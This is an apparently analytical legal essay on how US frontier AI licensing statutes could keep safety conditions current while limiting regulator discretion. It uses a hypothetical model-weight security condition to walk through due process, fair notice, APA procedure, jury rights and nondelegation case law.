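# Limiting Regulator Discretion in Frontier AI Licensing Without Freezing Safety Requirements

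## Why an AI license must be able to change, and why the regulator must be bound

A license, which some statutes call a permit, is government permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. Governments license factories, radio stations and nuclear reactors, and since 2023 American legislators and researchers have proposed licensing the most advanced AI models, usually called frontier models, or the companies that build them. A license normally comes with conditions, which are duties the holder must meet to keep it. Much of what a licensing regime achieves depends on how the regulator writes those conditions and what it takes to change them.

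A trained AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Suppose a license requires a developer to protect its weights from theft, a hypothetical duty called here the weight-security condition. A drafter could specify the encryption algorithm, the approved hardware and the number of employees who must sign off on a copy. The developer would know exactly what to do, but the text would soon be out of date. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the National Security Agency urged immediate action to upgrade cryptography standards after disclosures from the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic. A license that named one of the affected algorithms would require its holder to keep using weakened encryption until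 someone amended the license.

The drafter could instead write that the developer must "take adequate measures." That wording would never become outdated, but it would in effect let the regulator decide case by case what the law requires. A developer might learn what "adequate" meant only when the regulator proposed a fine, and a rival with identical controls might be held to a different standard. A workable condition has to change with the technology, through a process that limits the regulator's discretion over those changes.

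### Discretion, rules and orders

In law, a regulator's discretion is the range of choices lawfully open to it. In licensing, this covers granting a license, attaching conditions, changing them and revoking the license. A rule that requires "adequate measures" gives the regulator a great deal of discretion, while a rule that requires a named algorithm gives it almost none.

There are good reasons to give a regulator some discretion. Congress cannot know which method of attack will matter in three years, but an agency with security engineers on staff can find out and respond. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, thought speed might be the most important attribute of an AI regulator and wanted one free to react in a "bold and flexible manner." Discretion also lets officials act on dangers that nobody foresaw when writing the rules or tests. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An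 FDA for AI?*, point to the stress tests that preceded the 2008 financial crisis, none of which assumed a severe enough fall in house prices.

That room for interpretation also allows favoritism, since an official can read the same words leniently for a friendly company and harshly for a critic. It makes decisions unpredictable, because a developer may build its security around one official's view of what is adequate and then find that the next official disagrees. And it invites capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees, because the firms with the most engineers are best placed to define vague terms. Licensing can make these problems harder to correct. Carpenter and Ezell observe that a drug company whose profits depend on a stream of new products has strong reasons to keep the good opinion of the agency that must approve them. In their account, this makes companies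 behave well. But a company that needs future approvals will also be reluctant to sue over past decisions, so courts may never see some of the worst uses of the licensing power.

The main general check on federal agencies in American law is the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a 1946 statute that governs how agencies make rules and decide cases, and how courts review those actions. In rulemaking, an agency sets requirements for a whole class, usually by publishing a proposal, taking public comments, and issuing a final rule with its reasons. In adjudication, an agency decides the rights or duties of one named party on the facts of that party's case. The APA treats licensing as adjudication, and its definition of licensing includes amending a license or attaching conditions to it.

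The regulator could enforce the weight-security condition through a rule requiring every license holder to move to new encryption by a certain date, or through an adjudication ordering one developer to rebuild its access controls after a break-in. A court can set aside either as "arbitrary" or "capricious," for example if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave no reasoned explanation. A rule applies equally to competitors and lets them all comment before it is adopted, but it can take a year or more to make, while the technology changes within months. An order is quicker and can fit the facts of the case, but a regulator that relies on orders can make policy one company at a time, with less public scrutiny.

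### The proposals since 2023

Licensing had early support from both industry and Congress. OpenAI openly advocated it for powerful models in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). That year Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework that called for an independent body to license advanced models. Anderljung and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, treated licensing as one possible way to enforce safety standards, alongside registration and reporting. Smith explained that a regime could license the data center, the training of the model and its release separately or together. Smith warned against looking only at release, because a rival state might steal a model during training. To protect model weights, Smith suggested requiring access controls, programs against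 insider threats, and protections built into the hardware.

The first bill considered here, S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, stopped just short of a license. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced it on December 19, 2024, and it expired when that Congress ended about two weeks later. Before deploying a model, a developer would have had to run an evaluation designed by a new office in the Department of Commerce and submit the results. The head of the office could then open a review, had 90 days to finish it, and could prohibit deployment on finding insufficiently mitigated chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. If the office did nothing, the developer needed no further permission. For model weights, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would "develop or identify" security standards that developers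 would have to implement. A developer that fell short faced fines of up to $1 million a day, but the bill set no timetable or special procedure for revising those standards.

In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would assign testing to the Department of Energy and bar developers from deploying an advanced system unless they took part in the department's evaluation program.

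The House bill of July 2026 takes another course. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives, which Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, traces to a broader proposal called the Great American AI Act. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and sorts their developers by size:

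- Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model and must report critical safety incidents, among them the theft of weights.
- A large developer, with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years, must also register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce. It must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, meaning its own written protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and hire an outside auditor every year.
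- A very large developer, with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over the same period, must in addition retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to assess developers' safety measures.

Only the IVOs receive a license. No developer needs one to operate, and no model needs approval before release. The closest thing to a veto is an emergency power described in the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan. It lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model for a limited time on finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Weight security is one of the subjects a developer's framework must address. The developer would write the detail, and the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements by rule and review them at least once a year. The Under Secretary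 must revoke an IVO's license on finding that changes in technology have made the IVO's methods obsolete.

H.R. 9925 went to two House committees on July 23, the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's record of the bill, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), showed no further action as of early September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Senate negotiators were meanwhile drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

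By December 4, Trahan had put out a revised FRONTIER Act, which Hashim and colleagues describe as having no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte had not formally joined it. On December 3, Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would create a true licensing regime, requiring government approval before the release of each advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Secretary of Commerce block a release. Congress has enacted none of these. Any bill still pending when the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it.

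### Whether to license at all

The first argument for licensing is that it can act before harm occurs. A lawsuit comes afterward, which is little help if the harm is a catastrophe. Carpenter and Ezell add an argument about incentives, drawn from research on drug regulation. Under what they call approval regulation, a company must test its product before taking the next step, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether it may. The power to require tests and the power to refuse approval strengthen each other, because a company that cannot sell without approval tests more than it otherwise would and follows the regulator's methods more closely. This depends on conditions that the drug industry largely meets: the regulator can identify the product and the companies making it, tests can measure the risk, and outsiders can see that development and testing are going on. It also helps if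 the number of companies is fairly small. Frontier AI may meet some of these conditions, because training takes so much computing power that data center operators could notice it, and the cost may keep the number of developers low.

In other respects, AI fits the drug-approval model poorly, as Carpenter and Ezell themselves argue. A drug is one molecule, but fine-tuning an AI model or building new software around it can change its risks, so it is unclear when a change creates a new product that needs its own approval. Researchers have long experience of measuring liver damage from drugs, but nobody has a comparable list of what an AI model might do, let alone the probabilities. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues doubt that engineers agree on standards a license could enforce, or that government has the capacity to supervise them. They also warn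 that regulation can entrench powerful incumbents and reduce competition. These are serious objections to writing today's tests permanently into a licensing statute, but weaker reasons to have no statute at all, because regulators' discretion is harder to limit without one. The federal government restricted some model releases in June 2026 anyway, creating what the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation calls, in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a "de facto frontier AI licensing scheme."

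### Which licenses to learn from

Drug approval dominates the debate, but it offers limited guidance on how duties should change once a license is in force. A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, and the regulator has less leverage over the company. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments for further studies five years later. An abandoned drug also does little harm, while an unreleased model is still worth stealing, so a weight-security condition must apply before any product reaches the market. Three older American systems offer more guidance on changing a license's terms.

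Environmental permits are the closest precedent for the technical duties in an AI license. Under the Clean Water Act, a factory that discharges pollutants into a river needs a permit, which lasts at most five years, and many of its limits are based on what available technology can achieve. Regulators therefore have decades of practice in tightening requirements as methods improve. But an inspector can measure the pollutants in a sample from a pipe, and there is not yet a comparable way to measure how hard a set of model weights is to steal.

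Local governments often set the conditions of land-use permits project by project, much as an AI regulator might with a handful of developers. Courts have had to decide what officials may demand in return for a permit, and when new rules cannot be applied to an owner who has built in reliance on one. The analogy is imperfect because a landowner starts with constitutional property rights that an AI developer may not have in its license, and a finished building is usually costlier to alter than software. Most of the harm from a bad building also stays in the neighborhood.

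The vague standard in broadcast licensing has left room for both changing policy and political pressure. Under the Communications Act of 1934, the Federal Communications Commission licenses stations to serve the "public interest, convenience, and necessity." Courts have accepted unusually close control of broadcasters partly because frequencies are scarce, but that justification does not carry over to AI models, and a poor broadcaster does not threaten mass casualties. Nuclear regulation is a better comparison because it deals with rare disasters and a small number of license holders. European industrial permitting offers a different way to keep license conditions current.

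The relevant law is mainly American because the bills are federal and the APA would govern the licensing agency. Drafters in other countries could borrow the designs, but they would have to check how far their courts let a regulator change a license and what steps those courts require first.

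## What notice, hearing and clarity a license holder is owed

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government from taking anyone's life, liberty or property "without due process of law," and the Fourteenth Amendment binds the states in the same way. This guarantees an AI developer a minimum of fair procedure when a regulator takes away something the developer has a legal claim to. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) adds further steps, which Congress can change for a particular agency, but the constitutional minimum applies whatever the licensing statute provides.

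How much notice, hearing and clarity a developer can demand depends on whether it has an interest that the Constitution protects, whether the regulator is changing the terms for everyone or for one company, how much a fuller hearing would help and how much it would cost, and whether the developer could have known what its license required. Fines also raise the issue of the right to a jury.

### Applicants and holders

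A company that already has a license usually has stronger rights than one still applying. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a Wisconsin state university declined to renew professor David Roth's one-year contract and gave no reason. The Supreme Court held that the university owed Roth no hearing. Property protected by due process requires "a legitimate claim of entitlement," and the contract had promised only the one year. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), which concerned licenses already in use, Georgia suspended the license of any uninsured driver who had an accident and did not post security for the possible damages, without first letting the driver contest fault. The Court ruled that the state first had to hold a hearing on whether there was a reasonable possibility that the driver would be liable.

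Applicants sometimes have a claim too. Many lower courts find an entitlement where a statute requires the agency to license anyone who meets fixed criteria, though the Supreme Court has never settled the question. If the statute says the regulator "may" grant a license when it considers an applicant's security sufficient, the applicant has little basis for claiming an entitlement.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, apply both cases to the licensing of AI models. They think courts are unlikely to find a protected interest in a model that does not exist yet. But a developer that has spent heavily on design and code before training starts could argue that the spending created an expectation. They therefore advise Congress to specify at what stage a developer's entitlement begins and what the developer may expect before, during and after licensing. They also warn that a license with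 no end date creates an indefinite entitlement, and propose that licenses lapse unless the holder renews on time.

For the weight-security condition, a drafter could provide that the entitlement begins when the license issues, lasts for a stated term, and covers operation under the security conditions as the regulator lawfully amends them. A developer would then have little basis to claim a right to keep following the encryption rules from its first year, but it would still have a protected interest in not losing the license over a false accusation. Congress could not remove that protection by writing a weak procedure into the statute. In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a legislature may choose whether to create a property interest, but once it does, the Constitution determines what process is required to take it away.

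### Changes for a class and changes for one company

Even a license holder with a clear entitlement has no constitutional right to a hearing on every change. The rule for when a hearing is required comes from two disputes over property taxes in Denver, both reprinted in Open Casebook's *The Structure of Administrative Law*. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city charged landowners for paving their streets. It invited written objections and promised to hear them, but the city council then approved the charges at a special session without telling the objectors. The Supreme Court held the charges void because the landowners had a right to support their objections "by argument however brief, and, if need be, by proof, however informal."

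In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), state officials had raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40 percent, and a landowner complained that it had been given no hearing. The Court held that none was required. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that when a rule applies to more than a few people, giving each a direct voice is impractical, and that they are protected by their power over those who make the rule. He distinguished *Londoner* as a case about a small number of people, "exceptionally affected, in each case upon individual grounds."

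A regulation requiring hundreds of license holders to adopt new encryption would resemble *Bi-Metallic*, while an order requiring one developer to rebuild its access controls after a break-in would resemble *Londoner*. But a rule for every license holder in a frontier AI regime might apply to only three to six companies.

Appeals courts have not been consistent about whether a government decision that mainly affects one or a few parties entitles them to individual hearings. In *Anaconda Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed a limit on sulfur oxides for a Montana county where a single copper smelter was the only significant source. The smelter was emitting 64,000 pounds an hour and planned to cut that to 50,000, but the EPA's limit was 7,040. The company demanded a trial-type hearing with the right to cross-examine witnesses, and the Tenth Circuit refused.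 The court reasoned that many other people had a stake in the county's air, and that the company had spoken at a public hearing and then had 75 days to submit more material. In *Harris v. Riverside* (1990), however, the Ninth Circuit held that a landowner had a right to an individual hearing when a county revised its zoning plan knowing that the revision would rule out his planned use of his land.

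*Due Process and the Right to an Individualized Hearing* (Zoldan, 2023) reviews scholars' reasons for the distinction and finds each incomplete. The best known comes from administrative law scholar Kenneth Culp Davis, who separated facts about the parties (who did what, when and why) from general facts that bear on policy. The parties know the most about the first kind, so a hearing helps the agency get those facts right. On this view, a rule for four developers needs no individual hearings if it rests on a newly discovered flaw in an encryption algorithm. But if the regulator writes a rule for "any developer that has lost weights to an insider," knowing that only one has, that developer is owed a hearing because the rule depends on what happened at that company.

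Two other explanations that Zoldan discusses give less certain guidance for AI. The first is that the landowners in *Londoner* needed a hearing because they were too few to vote out the council. Four frontier developers also have few votes, but the largest can hire lobbyists, and a small new entrant has a better claim that politics will not protect it. The second is that a hearing guards against officials who single out a person they dislike. That danger is real in a small class, where officials know every member by name.

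Holmes's practical objection is much weaker when there are only four companies to hear. A regulator could invite each company to explain in writing how a proposed weight-security rule would affect its own systems, and answer those submissions in the final rule. *Anaconda* suggests courts would accept this in place of a trial-type hearing, at least where the reasons for the rule are general. The written exchange would also give the regulator a record to rely on if a developer sued.

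A regulator with so few license holders might also make the opposite mistake of skipping rulemaking and sending each of them the same order. Zoldan describes *Safari Club International v. Zinke* (2017), in which a federal agency barred imports of sport-hunted elephant trophies without taking public comment. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agencies, held that the ban was a rule because it covered all potential imports, so the agency should have followed notice-and-comment procedure. Four identical orders requiring new encryption would be open to the same challenge.

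A company that receives a harsher order than its rivals may also have an equal protection claim. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a village would connect a homeowner to the water supply only if she granted a 33-foot easement, though it asked her neighbors for 15 feet. The Supreme Court let her sue as a "class of one" on the ground that the difference was irrational. Mark and Scher think such a claim is very unlikely to defeat an AI regulator, but they advise the agency to record each developer's noncompliance so it can show why it treated one differently.

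### How much of a hearing

When due process does require a hearing, its form can range from an exchange of letters to something close to a trial. Courts choose by weighing three factors from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which the Supreme Court let the government stop a man's disability benefits before holding an evidentiary hearing:

- the private interest that the government's action will affect;
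- the risk that the existing procedure will lead to a wrong decision, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

The closest precedent for a security license is the D.C. Circuit's *China Telecom (Americas) Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2022). China Telecom, the American subsidiary of a Chinese state-owned enterprise, held authorizations to carry communications in the United States. Its authorizations for international service depended on a promise, made in a 2007 letter, to "take all practicable measures to prevent unauthorized access" to communications and American customer records. In April 2020 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ordered the company to show why it should keep its authorizations, and the company responded with a 72-page brief and 15 exhibits.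 The FCC opened revocation proceedings that December, then took public comments and received another 62 pages from the company. It revoked the authorizations in November 2021 without a live hearing.

The court held that this "paper hearing" was enough. It accepted that China Telecom had a significant interest in its authorizations, but saw little value in further procedure. The company had not disputed on appeal that the Chinese government ultimately owned it or that its foreign affiliates could reach American records. It contested the legal and policy conclusions that the FCC drew from those facts, which witnesses would not have helped to resolve. The court also gave heavy weight to the government's interest in national security.

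Suppose that intruders break into an AI developer, and the regulator proposes to tighten the developer's weight-security condition by cutting the number of employees who can copy the weights from forty to five. The developer's interest is substantial because it would have to reorganize its work, but it would keep its license, so it stands to lose far less than China Telecom did. The regulator could make a mistake, since it may not know that engineers need access to repair a model in service. The company can explain that in writing and submit access logs that record who uses the weights and how often. The government's interest is strong because nobody can recall a stolen copy. Written notice with the supporting evidence, a fair period to respond and a decision with reasons would probably satisfy *Mathews*.

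The case for a live hearing would be stronger if the regulator proposed to revoke the license because an executive had lied about the break-in. The company would have far more to lose, and the outcome might depend on whose account the regulator believed, which is the kind of dispute where live testimony and cross-examination help most. *China Telecom* would be weaker authority in that case, and a court might also look more closely at the claim of an American developer that contested the facts than at the claim of a company under a foreign government's control.

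Evidence from intelligence agencies complicates any such hearing. In *China Telecom*, the FCC held classified material that the company could not see. The judges read it privately to check that nothing in it helped the company, then decided the case on the unclassified record alone. If an intelligence agency told an AI regulator about an attempted theft, the regulator could protect its decision in the same way, by making sure the unclassified evidence was enough to support it.

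The FCC's statute had no provision for revoking these authorizations, which led to a second dispute over whether the agency had that power. In *China Unicom (Americas) Operations Limited v. Federal Communications Commission* (2024), the Ninth Circuit majority reasoned that the power to issue certificates implies the power to revoke them, and it rejected the company's procedural objections. Judge Carlos Bea dissented, concluding that the FCC could not revoke on its own initiative. The majority had interpreted the statute without deferring to the agency, as the Supreme Court had required earlier that year in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. An AI statute that expressly grants the powers to amend, suspend and revoke licenses would avoid the dispute over implied power. In a true emergency, courts may let a regulator act before any hearing.

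### Whether the company could have known

Under the doctrine of fair notice, a developer that has received a full hearing still has a good defense if nobody could have known the license required what the regulator now demands. The Environmental Law Reporter's summary *General Elec. Co. v. EPA* (1995) gives the two holdings of the leading case. General Electric drained transformers containing PCBs, a group of toxic chemicals, and rinsed them with solvent. It distilled the used solvent for recycling before incinerating it. The EPA read its regulations as requiring the company to incinerate the whole mixture immediately, and fined it $25,000. The D.C. Circuit upheld the EPA's reading as reasonable, but set aside the finding of liability and the fine because the company had not had fair warning of that reading.

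Under the court's test, a company acting in good faith must be able to identify the agency's standards with "ascertainable certainty" from the regulations and the agency's other public statements. The EPA's own offices had disagreed about what the rule meant, which counted against the agency. The court added that an agency can give notice by warning a company directly before starting enforcement. An AI regulator could therefore apply a reasonable new reading of "adequate measures" from the day it announces the change, but could not use that reading to punish a developer for what it did the year before.

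The D.C. Circuit extended the doctrine to the loss of a license in *Trinity Broadcasting of Florida v. FCC* (2000). The FCC had refused to renew a Miami television station's license because it concluded that the owner had wrongly relied on an exception for stations under minority control. Members of minorities held most seats on the relevant company's board, but the FCC read "control" to require control in practice as well. The court again found the agency's reading reasonable but its warning inadequate, so it vacated the refusal. An AI developer could make the same argument if the regulator refused to renew its license because it failed a security test that the regulator had never published.

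In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court unanimously set aside orders that applied a stricter FCC policy, announced in 2004, to programs Fox and ABC had broadcast earlier. For years before the change, the FCC had treated an isolated expletive or a brief moment of nudity on television as too fleeting to punish. Fox had not been fined, but the FCC could count the violation against it when setting later penalties, and the finding could harm its reputation. The Court left the FCC free to keep the new policy or change it again. The case therefore does little to stop a regulator from tightening a license condition for the future, provided the regulator does not judge past conduct by the new terms.

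Unclear requirements can also weaken a regulator's position in cases that never reach judgment. Mintz (2016), a law professor writing about the EPA, observed that courts had rejected too many of the agency's new regulations for lack of fair notice, and that ambiguity also weakened its staff in settlement talks or prevented enforcement altogether. A developer whose license requires only "adequate" security has the same advantage in settlement talks.

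*China Telecom* gives regulators only limited support for using vague license terms. The D.C. Circuit deferred to the FCC on what "all practicable measures" meant, but the company had good reason to know that access from China was a concern. While negotiating its letter, it had told the government that it would give notice before storing business records abroad. It later admitted storing some of them abroad for a time, and they remained accessible from China. A domestic developer that had never discussed with the government how many people could access its weights could argue more convincingly that it didn't know this was a concern. *Loper Bright* has also made courts less willing to accept agencies' legal interpretations, although it concerned statutes, not license terms.

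Applicants have sometimes won a broader right to know the criteria in advance. In *Hornsby v. Allen* (1964), a woman whom Atlanta had refused a liquor store license alleged that the city gave no reasons and let local politicians decide who received one. The Fifth Circuit held that if the city had no ascertainable standards for applicants to meet, the trial court must stop it from denying licenses until it adopted some. The Second Circuit followed this reasoning in a 1968 case about admission to public housing in New York City. But *Hornsby* came before *Roth*, and an applicant who invokes it today may first have to show an entitlement. *Hornsby* also does not require a federal agency to settle every question by rule, since the Supreme Court has long allowed agencies to develop policy through individual decisions. A drafter who wants applicants to know the security standard in advance should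 write a duty to publish it into the statute.

### The chance to comply under the APA

Section 558(c) of the APA protects license holders whether or not the Constitution does. According to the National Archives' text of the *Administrative Procedure Act*, before an agency begins proceedings to withdraw, suspend, revoke or annul a license, it must tell the holder in writing which facts or conduct may warrant the action and give the holder an opportunity "to demonstrate or achieve compliance with all lawful requirements." A developer that gave too many people the ability to copy its weights would therefore have a chance to correct the problem before the regulator began proceedings against its license.

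The agency can skip both steps if the holder's violation was willful, or if "public health, interest, or safety" requires faster action. The second exception could remove most of the protection in an AI regime, where nearly every license condition exists for public safety. The FCC relied on it in *China Telecom*, arguing that national security would have justified deciding on revocation without either step. The D.C. Circuit remarked that the company had not effectively refuted this, but the court did not need to rely on the exception. The FCC had asked the company more than once whether anything short of revocation would address its concerns, and the company had offered nothing that would. To keep the exception narrow, a drafter could require the AI regulator to explain in writing why it cannot wait for the holder to correct the particular violation.

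Section 558(c) requires this notice only for withdrawal, suspension, revocation or annulment of a license, not for amendments. A developer might argue that a drastic new condition amounts to a partial withdrawal, but it could not count on section 558(c) for time to adapt to an ordinary tightening of the weight-security condition. The licensing statute should therefore provide its own notice and compliance period.

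Section 558(c) also protects holders against delay. If a holder has made a timely and sufficient renewal application, a license for "an activity of a continuing nature" does not expire until the agency makes a final decision, so the agency cannot end the license by leaving the application unanswered. Storing and serving a model seem to be continuing activities, but a single training run might not be. The protection also limits the effect of Mark and Scher's advice to let licenses lapse. If a three-year license specified an encryption method that had since become weak, and the regulator took eighteen months past the expiry date to decide on renewal, the old condition would stay in force until then unless the regulator had a separate power to amend it.

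### Fines and the right to a jury

The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in lawsuits of the kind historically heard in English courts of law, and it now restricts how agencies impose fines. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could not impose civil penalties for securities fraud in in-house proceedings. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the remedy mattered most. Because a civil penalty punishes, the claim was "legal in nature," and securities fraud's close relationship to common-law fraud confirmed the result. The Court kept an exception for "public rights," a category that it has never fully defined and that had earlier covered some statutory duties with no common-law counterpart.

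The Supreme Court returned to *Jarkesy* in *FCC v. AT&T*, decided on June 4, 2026. The FCC had ordered four mobile carriers to pay penalties, ranging from about $12 million for Sprint to $80 million for T-Mobile, for failing to protect customers' location data. The carriers argued that *Jarkesy* entitled them to a jury. The Court ruled against them, eight to one, because an FCC penalty order is not binding. A carrier can refuse to pay, and the Department of Justice then has five years to sue and must prove the case afresh to a jury that gives the FCC's findings no weight. No interest accrues in the meantime, and the FCC may not hold the unpaid penalty against the carrier in other proceedings. According to *Supreme Court Decides Federal Communications Commission v. AT&T Inc*, a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, the Court compared the orders to a right-to-sue letter, a preliminary step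 required before a lawsuit.

It is uncertain whether a fine for weak protection of model weights would fall under *Jarkesy*. The developer could compare the charge to negligence, a common-law claim, and the government could reply that nobody had a common-law duty to secure model weights. Copying the FCC's procedure would avoid the question. The Congressional Research Service also suggests letting the accused company move an agency case to federal court, so that any company staying before the agency has chosen to give up a jury.

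The FCC's procedure has drawbacks for a regulator. The Department of Justice may have other priorities and decline to sue, although Congress could let the agency bring its own cases. If Congress copied the renewal safeguard too, the AI regulator would have to ignore an unresolved fine when deciding whether to renew a license. A jury would also decide whether a developer's security had been "adequate," which gives the regulator another reason to put measurable terms in the license. *Jarkesy* concerned money penalties, and courts have traditionally issued orders to do or stop doing something without a jury. A regulator should therefore be able to use its own proceedings to order a developer to improve its security, even where it would need a jury to collect a fine for the earlier failure.

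## Writing the statute: the safety standard and the coverage threshold

A regulator can write and revise the weight-security condition only if Congress gives it the power. Congress must specify in the licensing statute what level of safety the conditions should achieve and which models and developers they cover. If either provision is too vague, a court may reject the statute or the regulator may interpret the provision however it likes. Only another act of Congress can correct a provision that is too rigid.

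### How much Congress may leave to the regulator

Article I of the Constitution gives "all legislative Powers" to Congress. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not hand those powers to an agency, but it may let the agency decide how to carry out a policy Congress has chosen. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has asked whether the statute contains an "intelligible principle" for the agency to follow. The Court has found that principle missing only twice, both times in 1935.

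Broadcast licensing produced one of the most permissive decisions. In 1941 the FCC announced that it would refuse licenses to stations that signed certain contracts with networks, such as a promise not to carry any other network's programs. NBC argued that if the Communications Act's standard of "public interest, convenience, or necessity" authorized these rules, it was too indefinite to be constitutional. In *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943), the Court upheld the rules. It considered the phrase "as concrete as the complicated factors for judgment" in that field allowed, and interpreted it in light of the rest of the Act and the nature of radio. An AI statute that borrowed the phrase would lack such context unless Congress wrote it into the statute.

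In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court rejected, six to three, a challenge to a fund that supports service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Telephone companies pay into the fund, and the challengers objected that Congress had put no cap on what the FCC could collect. The statute required the FCC to raise an amount "sufficient" for the program, which the majority read as a ceiling as well as a floor. It also specified whom the program should serve and how to choose the services it supports.

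The most useful part of that statute for a drafter is its description of universal service as "an evolving level" of service, which the FCC must redefine periodically in light of advances in technology and a short list of considerations. Congress can therefore order an agency to keep a standard current, as long as it tells the agency what to consider. But three justices would have struck down the funding scheme, so a statute meant to last should probably give more guidance than the majority required.

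That guidance has to come from Congress. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Court upheld a provision telling the EPA to set air quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health." But it said an agency cannot fix an unconstitutionally open-ended statute by adopting its own limits. An AI regulator therefore could not fix such a statute by promising to use its power sparingly.

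### Why the power to update should be express

A statute can pass the intelligible-principle test and still not give the regulator the power it claims. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that asserts a power of great economic and political significance must point to clear authorization from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the EPA had authority to base limits for existing power plants on the "best system of emission reduction." The EPA had usually interpreted this as measures that made each plant run more cleanly, but in 2015 it also counted shifting electricity production from coal to gas, wind and solar. The Court held, six to three, that the phrase was too vague to authorize such a change in how the country generates power.

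In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), six Supreme Court justices held that a 1977 law letting the President "regulate" imports in an emergency did not authorize tariffs. Only three relied on the major questions doctrine, while the other three thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough. An express grant of power helps the regulator under either approach.

Suppose an AI statute lets the regulator require "reasonable cybersecurity," and after several thefts the regulator forbids developers to store weights outside a few approved data centers. A developer would argue that Congress did not mean that phrase to let the regulator reorganize the industry. The regulator would have a much better answer if the statute listed storage location, staff access and hardware as subjects of its security rules, and said it could tighten those rules as attacks improved. The same doctrine makes it risky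 to build a licensing regime out of older statutes. Mark and Scher conclude that Congress must pass new legislation before an agency can run one.

*Loper Bright*, which ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, supports the same conclusion. The Court said that a statute's meaning is fixed when Congress enacts it, and that an agency's interpretation deserves more respect if the agency adopted it early and kept to it. Both points make it harder for a regulator to keep up with technology by reinterpreting old statutory terms. If the regulator decided in 2027 that "reasonable cybersecurity" permitted remote access to weights and in 2029 that it did not, a court would ask which reading was right and would give the later one less respect.

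But the Court also recognized that Congress can let an agency define a term or fill in details, or can choose a flexible word such as "appropriate." A court then checks that the agency stayed within the limits of that authority and reasoned properly. A drafter can therefore write that the regulator "shall define by rule, and may revise, the measures required to protect model weights." The 2029 change would then be a new use of a power that Congress gave, and the regulator would have to justify it with evidence about attacks.

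### Standards that applicants can follow and evidence can support

A valid grant of power can still produce a standard that nobody can apply. In *Anderson v. City of Issaquah* (1993), an owner wanted to build a commercial building in Issaquah, Washington. The city code called for "harmonious" colors and for windows and doors of "appropriate proportions," and it discouraged monotony. The city's development commission repeatedly sent the owner back to revise his plans. One commissioner had driven along the street taking notes on its buildings, and others spoke of the feeling the street gave them. The owner changed the colors and reworked the facade, but the commission still rejected his plans.

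The Washington Court of Appeals held the design rules unconstitutionally vague and ordered the city to approve the project. It accepted that a city may regulate appearance, but found that these words gave no meaningful guidance to owners, architects or the commissioners. An official who decided whether a developer's security was "adequate" by recalling what other laboratories do would be acting much like the commissioner with his notes.

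*Issaquah* is a state appeals court decision and does not bind federal courts, which accepted an even broader phrase in *NBC*. But the two cases concern different problems. NBC complained that Congress had given the FCC too little guidance, while the FCC's own rules specified which contracts stations had to avoid. The owner in Issaquah had no such rules to read. A broad statutory standard is therefore much easier to defend if the regulator must publish a narrower one before it judges anyone. Publishing it also helps meet the fair notice requirement.

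A court can also strike down a clear criterion if the regulator cannot show that it serves its purpose. When several applicants competed for one radio license, the FCC favored owners who promised to help run the station, on the theory that they would be more attentive and know their communities better. Susan Bechtel applied for a license in Delaware without making that promise. In *Bechtel v. FCC* (1993), the D.C. Circuit held the preference arbitrary because, after 28 years, the FCC had no evidence that it produced any of the claimed benefits. Winners could also later sell their stations to owners who took no part in running them. The FCC suspended its comparative hearings after the decision, and in 1997 Congress largely replaced them with auctions.

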